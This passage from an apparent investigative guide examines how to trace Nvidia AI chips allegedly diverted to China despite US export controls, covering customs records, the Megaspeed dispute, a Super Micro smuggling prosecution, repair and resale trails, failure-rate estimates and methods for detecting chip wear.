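The shipments it did find are also open to some doubt. According to Tom's Hardware, some high-value entries had no figures for weight, freight or insurance, and some import values were suspiciously round. Some chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam, which has chip-testing facilities, so that leg could have an ordinary explanation. One Hong Kong importer accounted for $8.7 million on one day in March 2025. If that trade is part of the $13.4 million, it is about 65% of the total, and the "consistent pattern" C4ADS describes depends heavily on one company's paperwork. Customs data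 also don't show whether an exporter had a US licence.

Larger tender searches can still help identify whom to question. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and mapped 374 companies and institutions involved in buying A100, H100, A800 and H800 chips. A supplier that appears in many contracts is a sensible place to look for invoices. But the contract date may not be the export date. When Reuters found restricted chips in servers that Chinese entities had bought through resellers in 2024, it could not establish whether the resellers had acquired them before the rules tightened.

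### The Megaspeed dispute

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in South-east Asia. The dispute is over whether all the chips it imported stayed in the region. Unlike in the Shanghai rack case, no published serial number connects Megaspeed's purchases to equipment in China, so the argument is mostly about totals.

Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, compiled by the data firm Big Trade Data, to count Megaspeed's imports from its launch to November 2025. It found at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them Blackwells, according to a summary by Crypto News Navigator. That is about $34,000 per GPU, a believable price. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* reports that the *Financial Times* also arrived at $4.6 billion, but for a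 single Malaysian subsidiary between December 2024 and December 2025, using data from another firm, ImportGenius.

The two totals match, but they cover different companies and periods, and they probably rest on many of the same customs declarations. An investigator should not add them together or treat them as independent confirmation of each other.

According to the research institute Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. The gap needs explaining, but it is not yet an unaccounted-for balance in the strict sense, because the chips could be in storage, at sites in other countries or with a lawful buyer. NDTV also relays a report that Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary and found rows of racks without GPUs. Diversion would explain the empty racks, but so would moving the GPUs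 to another site.

Leases could help test the size of the gap. In April 2026 a Malaysian landlord ended Megaspeed's contract and gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is enough for about 45,600 chips, a third of Bloomberg's import count. Megaspeed had projects elsewhere, so one lease doesn't prove a shortfall, but all its leases together would show whether it ever had enough capacity for all the chips it bought. Investigators could also ask where the equipment went when a lease ended.

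Other company papers contain more information about customers than about location. Reuters reviewed records of $13.3 billion in deals, including a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems involving Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* notes that the documents do not identify the end users or show that hardware went to China. The order was part of an agreement to supply computing power from data centres outside China, where the chips would remain if the agreement was carried out as written.

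The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to officials cited in IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. The US Justice Department and Singapore are also investigating. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, citing a significant risk of involvement in diversion. The department can blacklist a company for such a risk without proving that any chip was diverted. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex has never diverted chips in breach of US restrictions.

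According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying Nvidia had studied all its GPU deployments and "counted every one". At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating. He also said that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on the no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

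Nvidia is better placed than any journalist to do such a count because it can compare serial numbers with its own production files. But it has not published the data, and Huang's claim, as he worded it, could be true even if chips were missing, as in the Kuala Lumpur example. If Megaspeed had imported 136,000 chips and deployed only 100,000, Nvidia could have counted every deployed GPU without accounting for the other 36,000.

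An outsider judging the count would need to know how many chips Nvidia and the server makers supplied, how many the inspectors found, and where and when they found them. The outsider would also need to know whether the inspectors checked serial numbers or only counted machines, which inspections failed, and whether anyone repeated them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the answer, so a third party should ideally do the comparison. For now, neither the customs totals nor Nvidia's count settles the dispute.

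### The March 2026 prosecution

Prosecutors can demand private messages, camera footage and internal company files that journalists rarely see. The case over the sale of about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers shows why this evidence matters. A grand jury indictment was filed in New York on 17 March 2026 and unsealed two days later, according to NonProArchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment charges Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and an outside contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to defraud the United States.

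Prosecutors allege that from 2024 the defendants arranged server sales to a South-east Asian firm, which the indictment calls "Company-1", intending the servers to go on to China. According to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*, the servers often went from assembly in the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1, and from there to Chinese buyers through brokers. The $2.5 billion is the value of the sales to Company-1, not of servers individually identified in China.

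Sales and shipping records can establish most of the route as far as Company-1, but not what the defendants knew. The indictment alleges that Company-1's executives supplied false documents to the manufacturer, and the U.S. Department of Justice says the scheme was designed to hide the true destination. To prove that, prosecutors have to compare the official paperwork with evidence of what people said and did at the time.

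One such item is a message from January 2025, in which Liaw allegedly told a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The US government had just announced a rule, since scrapped, that would have required licences for AI chip shipments to South-east Asia from mid-May. About a fifth of the shipments by value took place in the few weeks before that date. The timing supports the prosecutors' account, but an honest exporter would also have hurried to deliver before a new licence requirement. The message is more incriminating if other evidence shows that Liaw knew where the servers were going.

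The evidence about inspections is harder to explain innocently. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports that Sun allegedly sent an off-site compliance auditor photos and videos of servers in a rented warehouse. Prosecutors say these servers were the non-working replicas, and they cite surveillance footage of people changing the labels. Taken alone, the photos and videos would suggest that the equipment was where it should be. Records that suspects don't control can therefore contradict what the records they supply appear to show.

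Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported on 10 October that Sun has since pleaded guilty, while Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when the department announced the indictment. Sun's plea settles his own guilt and makes it more likely that there was a scheme, but it doesn't prove the allegations against Liaw. Super Micro, which the indictment does not name, says that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it is cooperating with the investigation.

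### What each document can fix

Several documents may repeat one person's account. If a reseller writes the invoice, the packing list and the end-user statement, their agreement shows little more than that the reseller was consistent. An official stamp on a customs entry doesn't make it independent evidence, because the entry usually contains what the importer or its agent declared. To judge how independent a document is, investigators should ask who supplied the information and whether anyone checked it against the equipment.

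The table is for cases where the suspect is the company that bought or held the chips. If the suspect is the server maker, its sales ledger and warranty data are no longer independent.

| Document | Who makes it | What it can fix | Independence from the suspected holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender or procurement contract | Buyer, with the winning supplier | Intended buyer, product and date; not delivery | Low to medium; better if the buyer is a public body with no part in the diversion |
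| Invoice | Seller | Seller, buyer and date; identity if it lists serial numbers | High if an uninvolved manufacturer issued it, low if a related reseller did |
| Customs entry | Importer, exporter or agent | Declared recipient, border and date; rarely identity | Low for the description, higher if an officer opened the shipment |
| Waybill | Carrier, using the shipper's description | Route, dates and named recipient; sometimes weight | Medium; the carrier sees the boxes but usually not the contents |
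| Warranty database | Manufacturer | Identity: maker and model | High, but the searcher supplies the serial number |
| Manufacturer's sales ledger | Manufacturer | Identity, first buyer and delivery date | High for later movements, though the manufacturer may want to defend its own sale |
| Data-centre lease | Landlord and tenant | Tenant, address, dates and maximum power; not identity | Medium to high if the landlord has no link to the tenant |
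| Acceptance test | Installer and buyer | Identity, place and date, if the log lists each chip | Medium; high only if an outside installer keeps its own copy |
| Insurance schedule | Insurer, usually from the owner's list | Insured party, address and period; sometimes identity | Low without an inspection, medium to high with one |
| Loan or collateral filing | Lender, often using the borrower's information | Borrower, lender and date; often place; identity if it gives serial numbers | Medium; high if the lender inspected the equipment |
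| Messages and camera footage | Participants; building or warehouse operator | Date and place; sometimes who knew what | High if investigators obtained the originals, low if the suspect selected them |

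## Repair and resale trails

Once a chip is running in a data centre, its owner may produce no new paperwork about it for years, until it breaks or someone sells it. A repair can leave very good evidence, because the technician has to know exactly which part is faulty and usually has no interest in where an export licence required it to be. An investigator's access to that evidence depends mostly on who did the repair.

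### What a repair leaves behind

The first repair records are the operator's own. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its AI machines. A monitoring system takes a suspect machine out of service, and a test suite runs for many hours. A technician then carries out a repair, and the cycle repeats until the machine passes or an expert takes over. This leaves a series of records of failed tests and repair actions, ending with a passed test.

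A machine has more than 100 replaceable units, and technicians often start by reseating a suspect part, which means taking it out and putting it back. The entries that matter for custody are swaps, because they replace a part with one that has a different serial number. Wen and colleagues mention that some actions are recorded wrongly, and if a technician reseats several parts at once, it may be impossible to tell which one was at fault.

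An owner who wants a replacement under warranty has to show the manufacturer that the chip is faulty. Under Nvidia's *RMA Process*, a 2023 guide to its return authorisations, the customer submits a log of the system's state and another from Nvidia's diagnostic tool. The system log includes output from nvidia-smi, which can report the GPU's identifiers. If the diagnostic finds nothing or cannot run, the customer also reports whether the fault follows the GPU into another machine and which application was running when the GPU failed. A single return file can therefore contain evidence of identity, date and use, though the application's name rests only on the customer's statement.

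When a customer with enterprise support reports a fault, Nvidia opens a numbered case, and an engineer confirms the fault before authorising a return. The support contract belongs to a named company and lists serial numbers where applicable. Customers must tell Nvidia when they relocate the equipment, so Nvidia may also have a history of the addresses customers have reported. When Nvidia sends the replacement first, the customer has 10 days after it arrives to ship the faulty unit back.

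Return records can explain changes that would otherwise look suspicious. Suppose three of the 800 chips near Kuala Lumpur fail and are replaced between the March and September inspections, so inspectors find three new chips in September. Nvidia's files should give the old and new serial numbers and the dates. But a return authorisation doesn't prove that the old part went back. For some products, Nvidia's *Enterprise Support Services* include an option to keep components that may hold sensitive data, so inspectors should also ask for proof of receipt.

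A server maker may also have the file. Dell's *How to identify a failed NVIDIA GPU (Slot) with Nvidia-SMI* tells support staff to match the faulty GPU to the server's support log, preferably by serial number. The table compares the records that the two kinds of repair usually leave.

| Trace | What it can show | Authorised return | Independent repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault report | Which GPU failed and when | Manufacturer or server maker has a copy | Owner and shop only, if anyone wrote one |
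| Return authorisation | Serial number, customer, case date | Yes | None |
| Test logs | That the GPU ran on a given date, if the clock was right | With the return file | On the shop's computers |
| Replaced memory or boards | Which identifiers changed | Manufacturer can link old and new serials | Only the shop may know |
| Invoice | Customer, date, price | Often none under warranty | Shop's accounts |
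| Spare-part orders | Rough volume of work, delivery address | Manufacturer's supply chain | Parts dealers; none for salvaged parts |

Nvidia can compare the serial number on a returned chip with its sales records. If it sold the chip to a Malaysian company and a different company asks for the repair, someone has transferred the chip, lawfully or not. Nvidia can't make this check on independent repairs. Most diverted chips that get repaired are repaired independently, so Nvidia's repair records are least complete for the chips that most need investigating.

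### The Shenzhen repair trade

The best-known evidence of independent repair is a July 2025 Reuters investigation, which BNN Bloomberg ran in full as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*. Two repair firms in Shenzhen said they were among around a dozen small companies offering to repair advanced Nvidia chips in China. They said they mostly fixed H100s, along with A100s and a range of other chips.

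One firm had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and began working on AI chips in late 2024. It said it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each. Its social media advertising showed a room for 256 servers, where it could simulate a customer's data centre to test repairs. The second firm had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them that year. It claimed to repair up to 200 a month, charging about 10% of a GPU's original price. Repair services include software testing, replacing fans and other broken parts, and diagnosing and repairing faults in circuit boards and memory.

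All these figures, including the number of competitors, come from the firms themselves, and the article cites no repair ledgers or outside count. Both firms were anonymous and had an interest in sounding busy, and "up to 500" may describe their best month or their capacity. Nvidia replied that only it and its authorised partners could provide the support customers need, and that using restricted products without that support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". This concerns whether such chips are worth running and doesn't contradict the firms' claim that customers keep bringing them in.

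The numbers grew as other outlets repeated them. The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* changed "around a dozen" to "at least a dozen". TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* assumed that all 12 firms might match the busiest one's claim, which would make 72,000 repairs a year. The second firm claimed only 200 repairs a month, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

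Later reporting supports the existence of the trade but does not update its size. In *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), the computer hardware outlet GamersNexus describes visiting independent repair shops in Asia that sometimes work on export-controlled GPUs. Demand for such hardware also persists. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, puts the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million, and at that price almost any feasible repair is worthwhile.

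A chip under repair in Shenzhen may have entered China under a licence or before the ban. The A100 had been on the market for more than two years when the United States banned its sale to China in September 2022. An H100 found there in 2025 is more suspicious, because the ban predates its launch. The investigator needs to know the model, and preferably the serial number, before drawing a conclusion from the repair.

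### From repairs to installed chips

A count of repairs can give a rough estimate of how many chips are in use. Suppose there are N chips, a fraction f of them fail each year, and owners send a fraction s of the failed ones for repair. The shops then receive N × f × s chips a year. If R is the number of repairs a year, then

N = R / (f × s)

If the first Shenzhen firm really repaired 500 chips every month, R would be 6,000 a year. Assuming that half of failed chips are sent for repair (s = 0.5), N would be 6,000 / (0.09 × 0.5), or about 133,000, at a failure rate of 9%, and 400,000 at a failure rate of 3%. There is no good source for s. The failure rate has better sources, but they disagree.

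The 9% comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 405B model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, 58.7% of them from GPU issues. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* took the 148 interruptions from GPU failures and the 72 from GPU memory, and projected them over a year for the cluster's 16,384 H100s:

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9%

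The published percentages don't quite match the counts, since 148 is 35% of 419, not the 30.1% given, but using the lower percentage would still give a rate of about 8%. Secondary sources such as *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers* also give the 9% rate, but they aren't independent support because their figure is based on the same 54 days.

A newer Meta study, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), suggests a lower rate. It reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused 22.9% of them and faulty GPU computation 7.4%. If each server has eight GPUs, these two causes together give a rate of about 3% per GPU a year. Including all faults in devices on the server's PCI bus, a category that covers both GPUs and storage drives, would raise the rate to about 5%.

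Better chips may not explain all of the fall since Llama 3. Salpekar and colleagues credit fixes for particular faults and "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolation stops a faulty GPU from interrupting the job again but doesn't repair it.

The Reuters sources in China suggest a much higher rate. They said a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which implies that roughly 20% to 50% need repair each year. This figure is trade opinion, and repairers see mostly broken chips. But it is more relevant here than Meta's rates, because the same sources described chips that had been running around the clock for years, while Meta can choose healthy machines and discard the rest.

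| Annual failure rate | Basis | Chips in use if owners send half the failures for repair | Chips in use if they send all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Salpekar and colleagues | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 9% | Llama 3 | 133,000 | 67,000 |
| 20% | One repair every five years | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| 50% | One repair every two years | 24,000 | 12,000 |

All eight results depend on the firm's claim being true, and the largest is more than 30 times the smallest. The lower rows seem more plausible for old chips that owners cannot easily replace. They are also closer to US officials' 2025 estimate of about 25,000 restricted chips in China, though the rows and the estimate measure different things. The repair firm also handles chips that entered China lawfully, and it has competitors whose customers it never sees.

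The same formula can be used to check TechRadar's reading. If the failure rate is 9% and half the failed chips are sent for repair, 72,000 repairs a year would imply 1.6 million chips, more than ten times the 115,000 in the 2025 building plans for western China.

### Why interruptions are not repairs

Both of Meta's rates measure interruptions to a training job, and most interruptions don't lead to a chip going to a workshop. Some aren't caused by faults. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 9,582 manual interruptions, most of them made because engineers wanted to change the code or test a new configuration.

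Even genuine GPU errors often need no repair. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs that had 17 failures in 55 days. Ten of these produced a GPU error code, which projects to 13% of the GPUs over a year. The standard response to each of those ten codes is to reset the GPU, reboot the server or restart the job, so there could be no repairs even at that rate.

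GPUs can also work around some memory damage by replacing a faulty row of memory with a spare. Nvidia's *RMA Policy* makes a GPU eligible for return only when this remapping fails, for example because a section of memory already has eight replaced rows or the GPU has made 512 replacements in total. A GPU that seems dead may also be fine, because faulty motherboards, slots and power supplies often produce the same symptoms, according to *GPU Hardware Failure*, a support page from the server seller Exxact.

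One bad machine can account for many interruptions. At Meta, 37 interruptions due to numerical errors came from seven host machines. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) notes that machines that have failed before are more likely to fail again, even after repair. The Shenzhen firm's 6,000 repairs a year could therefore involve far fewer than 6,000 different chips.

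Other studies widen the range further. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM and says many of the failures needed repair by the vendor, but it does not make clear whether the rates are for GPUs, servers or something else. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that GPU memory on a research system went more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware. In Meta's newer job, by contrast, memory was the largest single cause of interruptions. If fleets differ this much in which part fails, an investigator shouldn't expect one failure rate to apply to all of them.

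The formula therefore estimates the total only to within an order of magnitude at best. A repair shop's intake ledger would be much more useful. If it listed serial numbers, investigators could count distinct chips and ask Nvidia who first bought each one. Unlike an estimate of the total, a dated entry would also show that a particular chip was in Shenzhen at that time.

### When no chips come back

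The same arithmetic can test an operator's claim about a fleet of known size. The operator of the 200 chips missing near Kuala Lumpur, for example, might say they are running at another site under warranty. If 3% fail each year and the operator returns half of those, Nvidia should expect three returns a year. If failures are independent, the chance of no returns in a year is about 5%. Diverted chips would almost certainly produce none, so a year without returns is about 20 times as likely if the chips were diverted as it is if the operator's account is true.

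That ratio depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. If only 1% fail, the expected number of returns is one, the chance of none is 37%, and the ratio drops to less than 3. Failures that cluster in a few machines would also make a year without returns more likely. The comparison covers only two explanations and omits others, such as the chips sitting unused in a warehouse, where they wouldn't break.

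### Resale and refurbishment

Resale evidence also requires estimating a hidden total from a visible count. An advertisement shows that someone claims to be able to supply a chip, but the seller may not have one, and several brokers can advertise the same stock. GamersNexus met middlemen whose business was to connect buyers with suppliers. To estimate the number of chips for sale, an investigator has to divide the number of listings by the average number of advertisements per chip. To then estimate the number in use, the investigator needs the share of chips that owners put up for sale each year.

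Suppose investigators find 300 listings over a year and each chip appears three times, so the listings cover 100 chips. If owners offer 20% of their chips for sale in a year, about 500 are in use, but if they offer 5%, there are 2,000. As with repairs, the estimate depends mostly on this uncertain share. A listing with a photograph of a legible serial number may be more useful than the other 299, provided the photograph shows the item on sale.

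Refurbishers keep better intake records because they have to know what they bought. *Reverse Supply Chains in Semiconductor / IC Industry* (2026), a set of unsigned research notes, describes disposal firms that decommission data-centre equipment, wipe its data, resell it, harvest parts and recycle the rest. It also lists refurbishment programmes at Dell, HPE and Supermicro with one- to two-year warranties. A refurbisher that offers a warranty has good reason to record the serial number, test result and date of sale. Its intake record would also name the previous owner, so an investigator could identify both parties to the transfer.

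A decommissioning certificate shows that an operator took equipment out of service, but not that anyone destroyed it, since the same firm may resell it. A data-wiping certificate may cover only the storage drives. Neither certificate should reduce the unaccounted-for balance without a list of the individual GPUs and evidence of where they went.

Retirement records can also refute a seller's account of where hardware came from. The blogger Sean Goedecke reports that the head of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. If that is right, there was reason to doubt any broker who was offering used A100 servers from AWS a month earlier.

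Nvidia's enterprise support contract is not transferable, and Nvidia may end it when the product changes hands. A resale therefore produces no warranty transfer that names the new owner, and the seller has little reason to tell Nvidia. Nvidia may learn of the sale only if the new owner requests support for a serial number registered to someone else. Some refurbishers' warranties might identify the new owner, but only for chips that pass through their programmes.

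### One chip with two histories, or none

Repair and resale records are harder to use when someone combines parts from different GPUs. The repair shops that GamersNexus visited salvage working silicon from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs, and some rebuild the GPUs with more memory than Nvidia's official versions. An H100's memory is harder to change because it shares a package with the GPU die, and *Reverse Supply Chains* notes that even specialist depots often cannot replace it. A shop would more likely have to move the whole package to another board.

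Suppose two H100s fail, the first with a working package on a damaged board and the second with a dead package on a working board. A shop mounts the first package on the second board and sells the repaired GPU. Its board serial number matches the second GPU's invoices, while its UUID and identity key match the first GPU's operating logs. All these records may be accurate, but an investigator who assigns them to one chip could conclude that it was in Texas and Penang on the same day.

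The device might equally have no traceable history. If the shop uses a spare board that was never part of a complete GPU, the board's serial number may not appear in any sales ledger. If nobody saved the UUID while the package was on its original board, the UUID won't match any earlier record either. Nvidia might still recognise the identity key, but an investigator without its help couldn't link the working H100 to earlier records.

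Investigators can detect a rebuilt device by reading the board and chip identifiers together and comparing them with the pair that left the factory. If they don't match, someone rebuilt the device between the last record of the old pair and the first record of the new one. Rebuilding also complicates the count. Two H100s went into the shop and one came out, so an inventory of board serials and an inventory of UUIDs will each list one GPU as missing, but not the same one. To write off the second chip, investigators need evidence of what happened to the dead package, which they should request from the repair shop.

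## Physical wear as a record of use

A GPU that never breaks down and never changes owner leaves no repair or resale trail, but running it still wears its transistors, and most of that wear is permanent. Suppose the operator near Kuala Lumpur presents the 200 missing chips a year later, in crates, and says they were in a warehouse the whole time. If an examiner could show that the chips had spent most of that year running, that would contradict the operator's account.

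Most methods for detecting wear in a chip come from efforts to catch dealers who salvage old chips from circuit boards and sell them as new. *Silicon Dating* (Williams, Lind and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that these recycled chips make up 80 to 90% of all counterfeit chips in circulation. The methods work to some extent on microcontrollers (the small processors inside appliances and sensors) and on FPGAs (chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after purchase). A limited search found no published test on a data-centre GPU such as the H100, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on one.

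### How use changes a chip

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. In bias temperature instability (BTI), the electric field and heat create defects in and around the thin insulating layer under the gate while the transistor is on. These defects raise the threshold voltage, so the transistor switches more slowly. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the damage builds up faster at higher voltages and temperatures, and in transistors that are on more of the time. A transistor partly recovers while it is off.

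Hot-carrier damage occurs when a transistor switches and some electrons gain enough energy to enter the insulating layer and get stuck there. The trapped electrons raise the threshold voltage and change the current that the transistor can carry. The damage depends on how often a transistor switches, so it is worst in busy circuits. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (Vakil, Niknia and colleagues, 2020) describes hot-carrier damage and bias temperature instability (BTI) as the two leading causes of slowdown in ageing chips.

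In electromigration, a strong current gradually pushes metal atoms along a wire in the chip, thinning it in places until its resistance rises and it may break. Tests for used chips mostly look for the other two effects.

Examiners can rarely measure a single transistor inside a finished chip, so they measure a small circuit instead, usually a ring oscillator. This is a loop with an odd number of inverters, each of which turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Because the number is odd, the signal never settles, and it flips back and forth at a frequency that depends on how fast the transistors switch. Transistors switch more slowly as they age, so the frequency falls.

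A chip's speed doesn't fall by much with use. Sobas and Marc (2023), in *Degradation Measurement and Modelling under Ageing in a 16 nm FinFET FPGA*, ran 5,103 ring oscillators in nine FPGAs for up to 8,000 hours, or about 11 months. Each FPGA had its own combination of temperature and voltage, from normal conditions up to 115 °C and 1.3 times the normal voltage. The oscillators slowed by at most 1%, and by only about 0.2% near normal conditions. Before the test, manufacturing differences had already made the speeds of oscillators of the same design differ by up to 10% between FPGAs, about 50 times the slowdown near normal conditions.

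The same problem appears in equipment in service. *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor* (Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements taken every two hours for 280 days from 298 FPGAs in a particle accelerator near Hamburg. The median slowdown was 0.064%. The FPGAs had been in service for about seven years, well past the early months when chips age fastest. During the study, technicians replaced one device with another from a different facility, and the replacement ran 11.24% slower. An examiner who knew only the two frequencies might have attributed the difference to extreme wear.

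### Three ways to find the starting point

To measure a chip's wear, an examiner has to know how fast the chip was when it was new, or find a method that doesn't require knowing. Researchers have tried three approaches.

One way to measure a chip's wear is to build an ageing sensor into it. The simplest version has two ring oscillators, one that runs constantly and another that runs only during a check. The gap between their frequencies shows how much the first has aged. Vakil and colleagues point out that manufacturing differences between the two oscillators make this inaccurate. A later design uses permanent memory to store the oscillator's frequency when new, protected by a digital signature, and compares later readings with it. Williams and colleagues cite accuracy above 99% for ring-oscillator sensors after a month of moderate use.

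Williams and colleagues knew of no systems on the market with hardware for detecting recycled chips. Chipmakers can fit such sensors, since IBM put a BTI monitor in its z196 mainframe processor, according to Lanzieri and colleagues. A future AI chip could have one too, but that would not help verify the millions of chips already sold.

The second approach is to measure the chip at the factory and compare later measurements with that baseline. This form of enrolment records two traits, a stable one that identifies the chip and one that changes with use. According to Williams and colleagues, versions that take both traits from the chip's memory detect used chips about as well as built-in sensors do. The accelerator study by Lanzieri and colleagues shows how much a baseline helps. Between readings taken six months apart, the median slowdown was only 0.05%, yet every device that had stayed in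 place had slowed. In earlier work on the same equipment, they had also found a significant difference between boards in service and boards in storage, the distinction an examiner would want to draw for the crated chips.

A baseline also reveals when a chip has been substituted. Lanzieri and colleagues scored each device by how far its change in speed lay from the median change. They treated scores above 3.5 or below −3.5 as abnormal, and the replacement device scored −1,072.

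If nobody measured the chip when it was new, other new chips of the same model can serve as a reference. In *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis*, Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik (2023) send a radio-frequency signal into the circuit that supplies the chip's power and measure how much bounces back. Ageing raises the transistors' resistance and lowers their capacitance, which changes the reflection. The chip can stay soldered to its board and doesn't need to run special test software.

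In one study, researchers measured reflections from 12 genuine microcontrollers from one family and 10 from another, then aged one chip from each family for 216 hours at 5.5 volts instead of the usual 3.3. Both aged chips' reflections fell outside the range expected of genuine chips, in the frequency bands where the chip itself has the most influence. This is reasonable evidence that aging can change the reflections detectably, but two aged chips are far too few to estimate how often the method would miss a used chip. The researchers also aged both chips by overvoltage rather than by years of ordinary use.

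The third approach matters most when records are missing, because it needs neither a sensor nor a baseline. The examiner compares parts of the chip with each other, or with a property shared by all new chips. *Unsupervised Recycled FPGA Detection Using Symmetry Analysis* (2023) compares the speeds of neighbouring circuit paths that mirror each other. These speeds should be closely related in a new FPGA, and ageing disturbs that relationship.

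Vakil and colleagues apply a similar idea to ordinary chips. They use the chip's design files to predict which signal paths will slow most with age and which least. A model learns how the factory's process has changed the speeds of the first group, then predicts the speeds of the second. The predictions fit both groups if the chip is new, but only the first if it has been used.

In simulations of five circuits, the average gap between the groups was close to zero at first, and between 12 and 36 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) after one month of use. The method counted any circuit with a gap above 10 picoseconds as used, so it classified all five correctly, both then and in every later month up to a year. These are good results for a simulation, but the simulations assumed a constant 125 °C, and no physical chip was tested. To use the method on an Nvidia GPU, an examiner would also need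 Nvidia's design files.

### What stored data does to memory

*Silicon Dating* comes closest to the case of missing records. Williams and colleagues assume that nobody measured the chip when it was new, that it has no ageing sensor and, in the basic version of their method, that nobody knows what software it ran. They get their evidence from static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside almost every processor.

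An SRAM cell stores one bit in a pair of inverters that hold each other's state. When the power comes on, the inverter whose transistor has the lower threshold voltage usually switches first and sets the cell's value. Small manufacturing differences determine that value in most cells. In the microcontroller that Williams and colleagues studied most closely, about 88% of cells started with the same value in all 51 trials.

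Use changes the odds as follows:

1. While a cell holds a bit, only one of its two inverters is conducting.
2. BTI raises the threshold voltage on that side.
3. At the next start, that side is slower and more likely to lose the race.
4. The cell therefore tends to start with the opposite of the value it used to hold.

Programs store 0s more often than 1s, so these shifts don't cancel out across the whole memory. Williams and colleagues simulated five typical programs for small devices and found that the average bit was a 1 only 22.7% of the time. A used chip should therefore start up with more 1s than a new one, which has roughly equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

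They checked the part of this claim about new chips on 26 microcontrollers from three families: 18 MSP430s and six MSP432s from Texas Instruments, and two EFM32s from Silicon Labs. The starting value of any single cell was unpredictable, but the total number of 1s was consistent within each family. In the MSP430s, the average chance of a cell starting as a 1 was 51.9%, with a standard deviation between chips of 1.5 percentage points.

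In the ageing test, each of five MSP430 chips ran a different one of the five programs at 80 °C and 4.75 volts instead of 20 °C and 3.3 volts. By the paper's formula, an hour under these conditions equalled 280 hours of ordinary use, so 156 hours represented about five years. The table gives the average share of chips that the method then correctly classified as new or used, where guessing would score 50%.

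| What the examiner knows about the software | After about five months of use | After about five years of use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.9% | 84.1% |
| Which program the chip ran | 82.8% | 92.0% |

The 84.1% accuracy still depends on some knowledge of the hardware, because the method accounts for alternating bands of cells in the MSP430's memory that are biased towards 0 or 1. Without that information, accuracy after five years falls to 79.3%.

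Williams and colleagues based these figures on 1,000 virtual new chips and 1,000 virtual used ones, which they generated from the spread of scores among the 18 new chips and the changes they saw in the five aged ones. The large number of virtual chips makes the percentages look more precise than they are, because they still depend on 23 measurements, and each program ran on a single chip. When they selected chips to give about twice as much variation between new devices, accuracy without knowledge of the software dropped from 84.1% to 68.4%.

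Accuracy also varied a lot between programs. After five years, the method correctly classified 95.3% of chips for a simple controller program that keeps most bits fixed, but only 76.5% for another control program. Accuracy fell to 69.7% for a program that filled the memory with English text, because text has a more even mix of 0s and 1s, and it should be lower still for encrypted data.

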